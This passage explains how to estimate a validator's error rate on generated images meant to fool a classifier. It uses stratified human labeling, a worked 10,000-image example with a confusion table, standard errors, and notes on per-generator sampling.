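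Suppose the validator accepts A images and rejects R. Let p be the share of sampled accepted images that people call invalid, and r the share of sampled rejected images that they call valid. The estimated error rate is

E = (A·p + R·r) / (A + R),

and its standard error, with samples of n₁ accepted and n₂ rejected images, is approximately

√(A²·p(1 − p)/n₁ + R²·r(1 − r)/n₂) / (A + R).

For example, a generator might produce 10,000 images that fool the classifier, of which the validator accepts 8,000 and rejects 2,000. People label 200 images from each group and find 10 invalid images among the accepted ones (5%) and 80 valid images among the rejected ones (40%). In the whole batch, then, the validator wrongly accepted about 400 images and wrongly rejected about 800.

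| | People would call valid | People would call invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Rejected | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The validator misclassifies about 1,200 images, or 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. Accepting every image would give an error rate of 16%. The validator rejects 75% of the invalid images and accepts 90% of the valid ones. Pooling the 400 labels without weighting would give an error rate of 90/400, or 22.5%, because rejected images make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the batch.

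For someone who will use only the accepted images, the important figure is the 5% of them that are invalid. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4% to 9%, or roughly 190 to 720 invalid images. If that range is too wide, labeling more of the accepted images would narrow it.

If the people name the class they see, the same sample also gives an estimate of how many accepted images kept their label. Suppose 150 of the 200 are valid and still show the seed's class. Then an estimated 6,000 of the 8,000 accepted images (8,000 × 0.75) are true errors, compared with the 10,000 failures the generator recorded.

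A validator can work well on images from one generator and fail on images from another, so each generator needs its own samples. A tester who retrains the validator or changes its threshold after seeing the results also needs new samples to measure the revised version.
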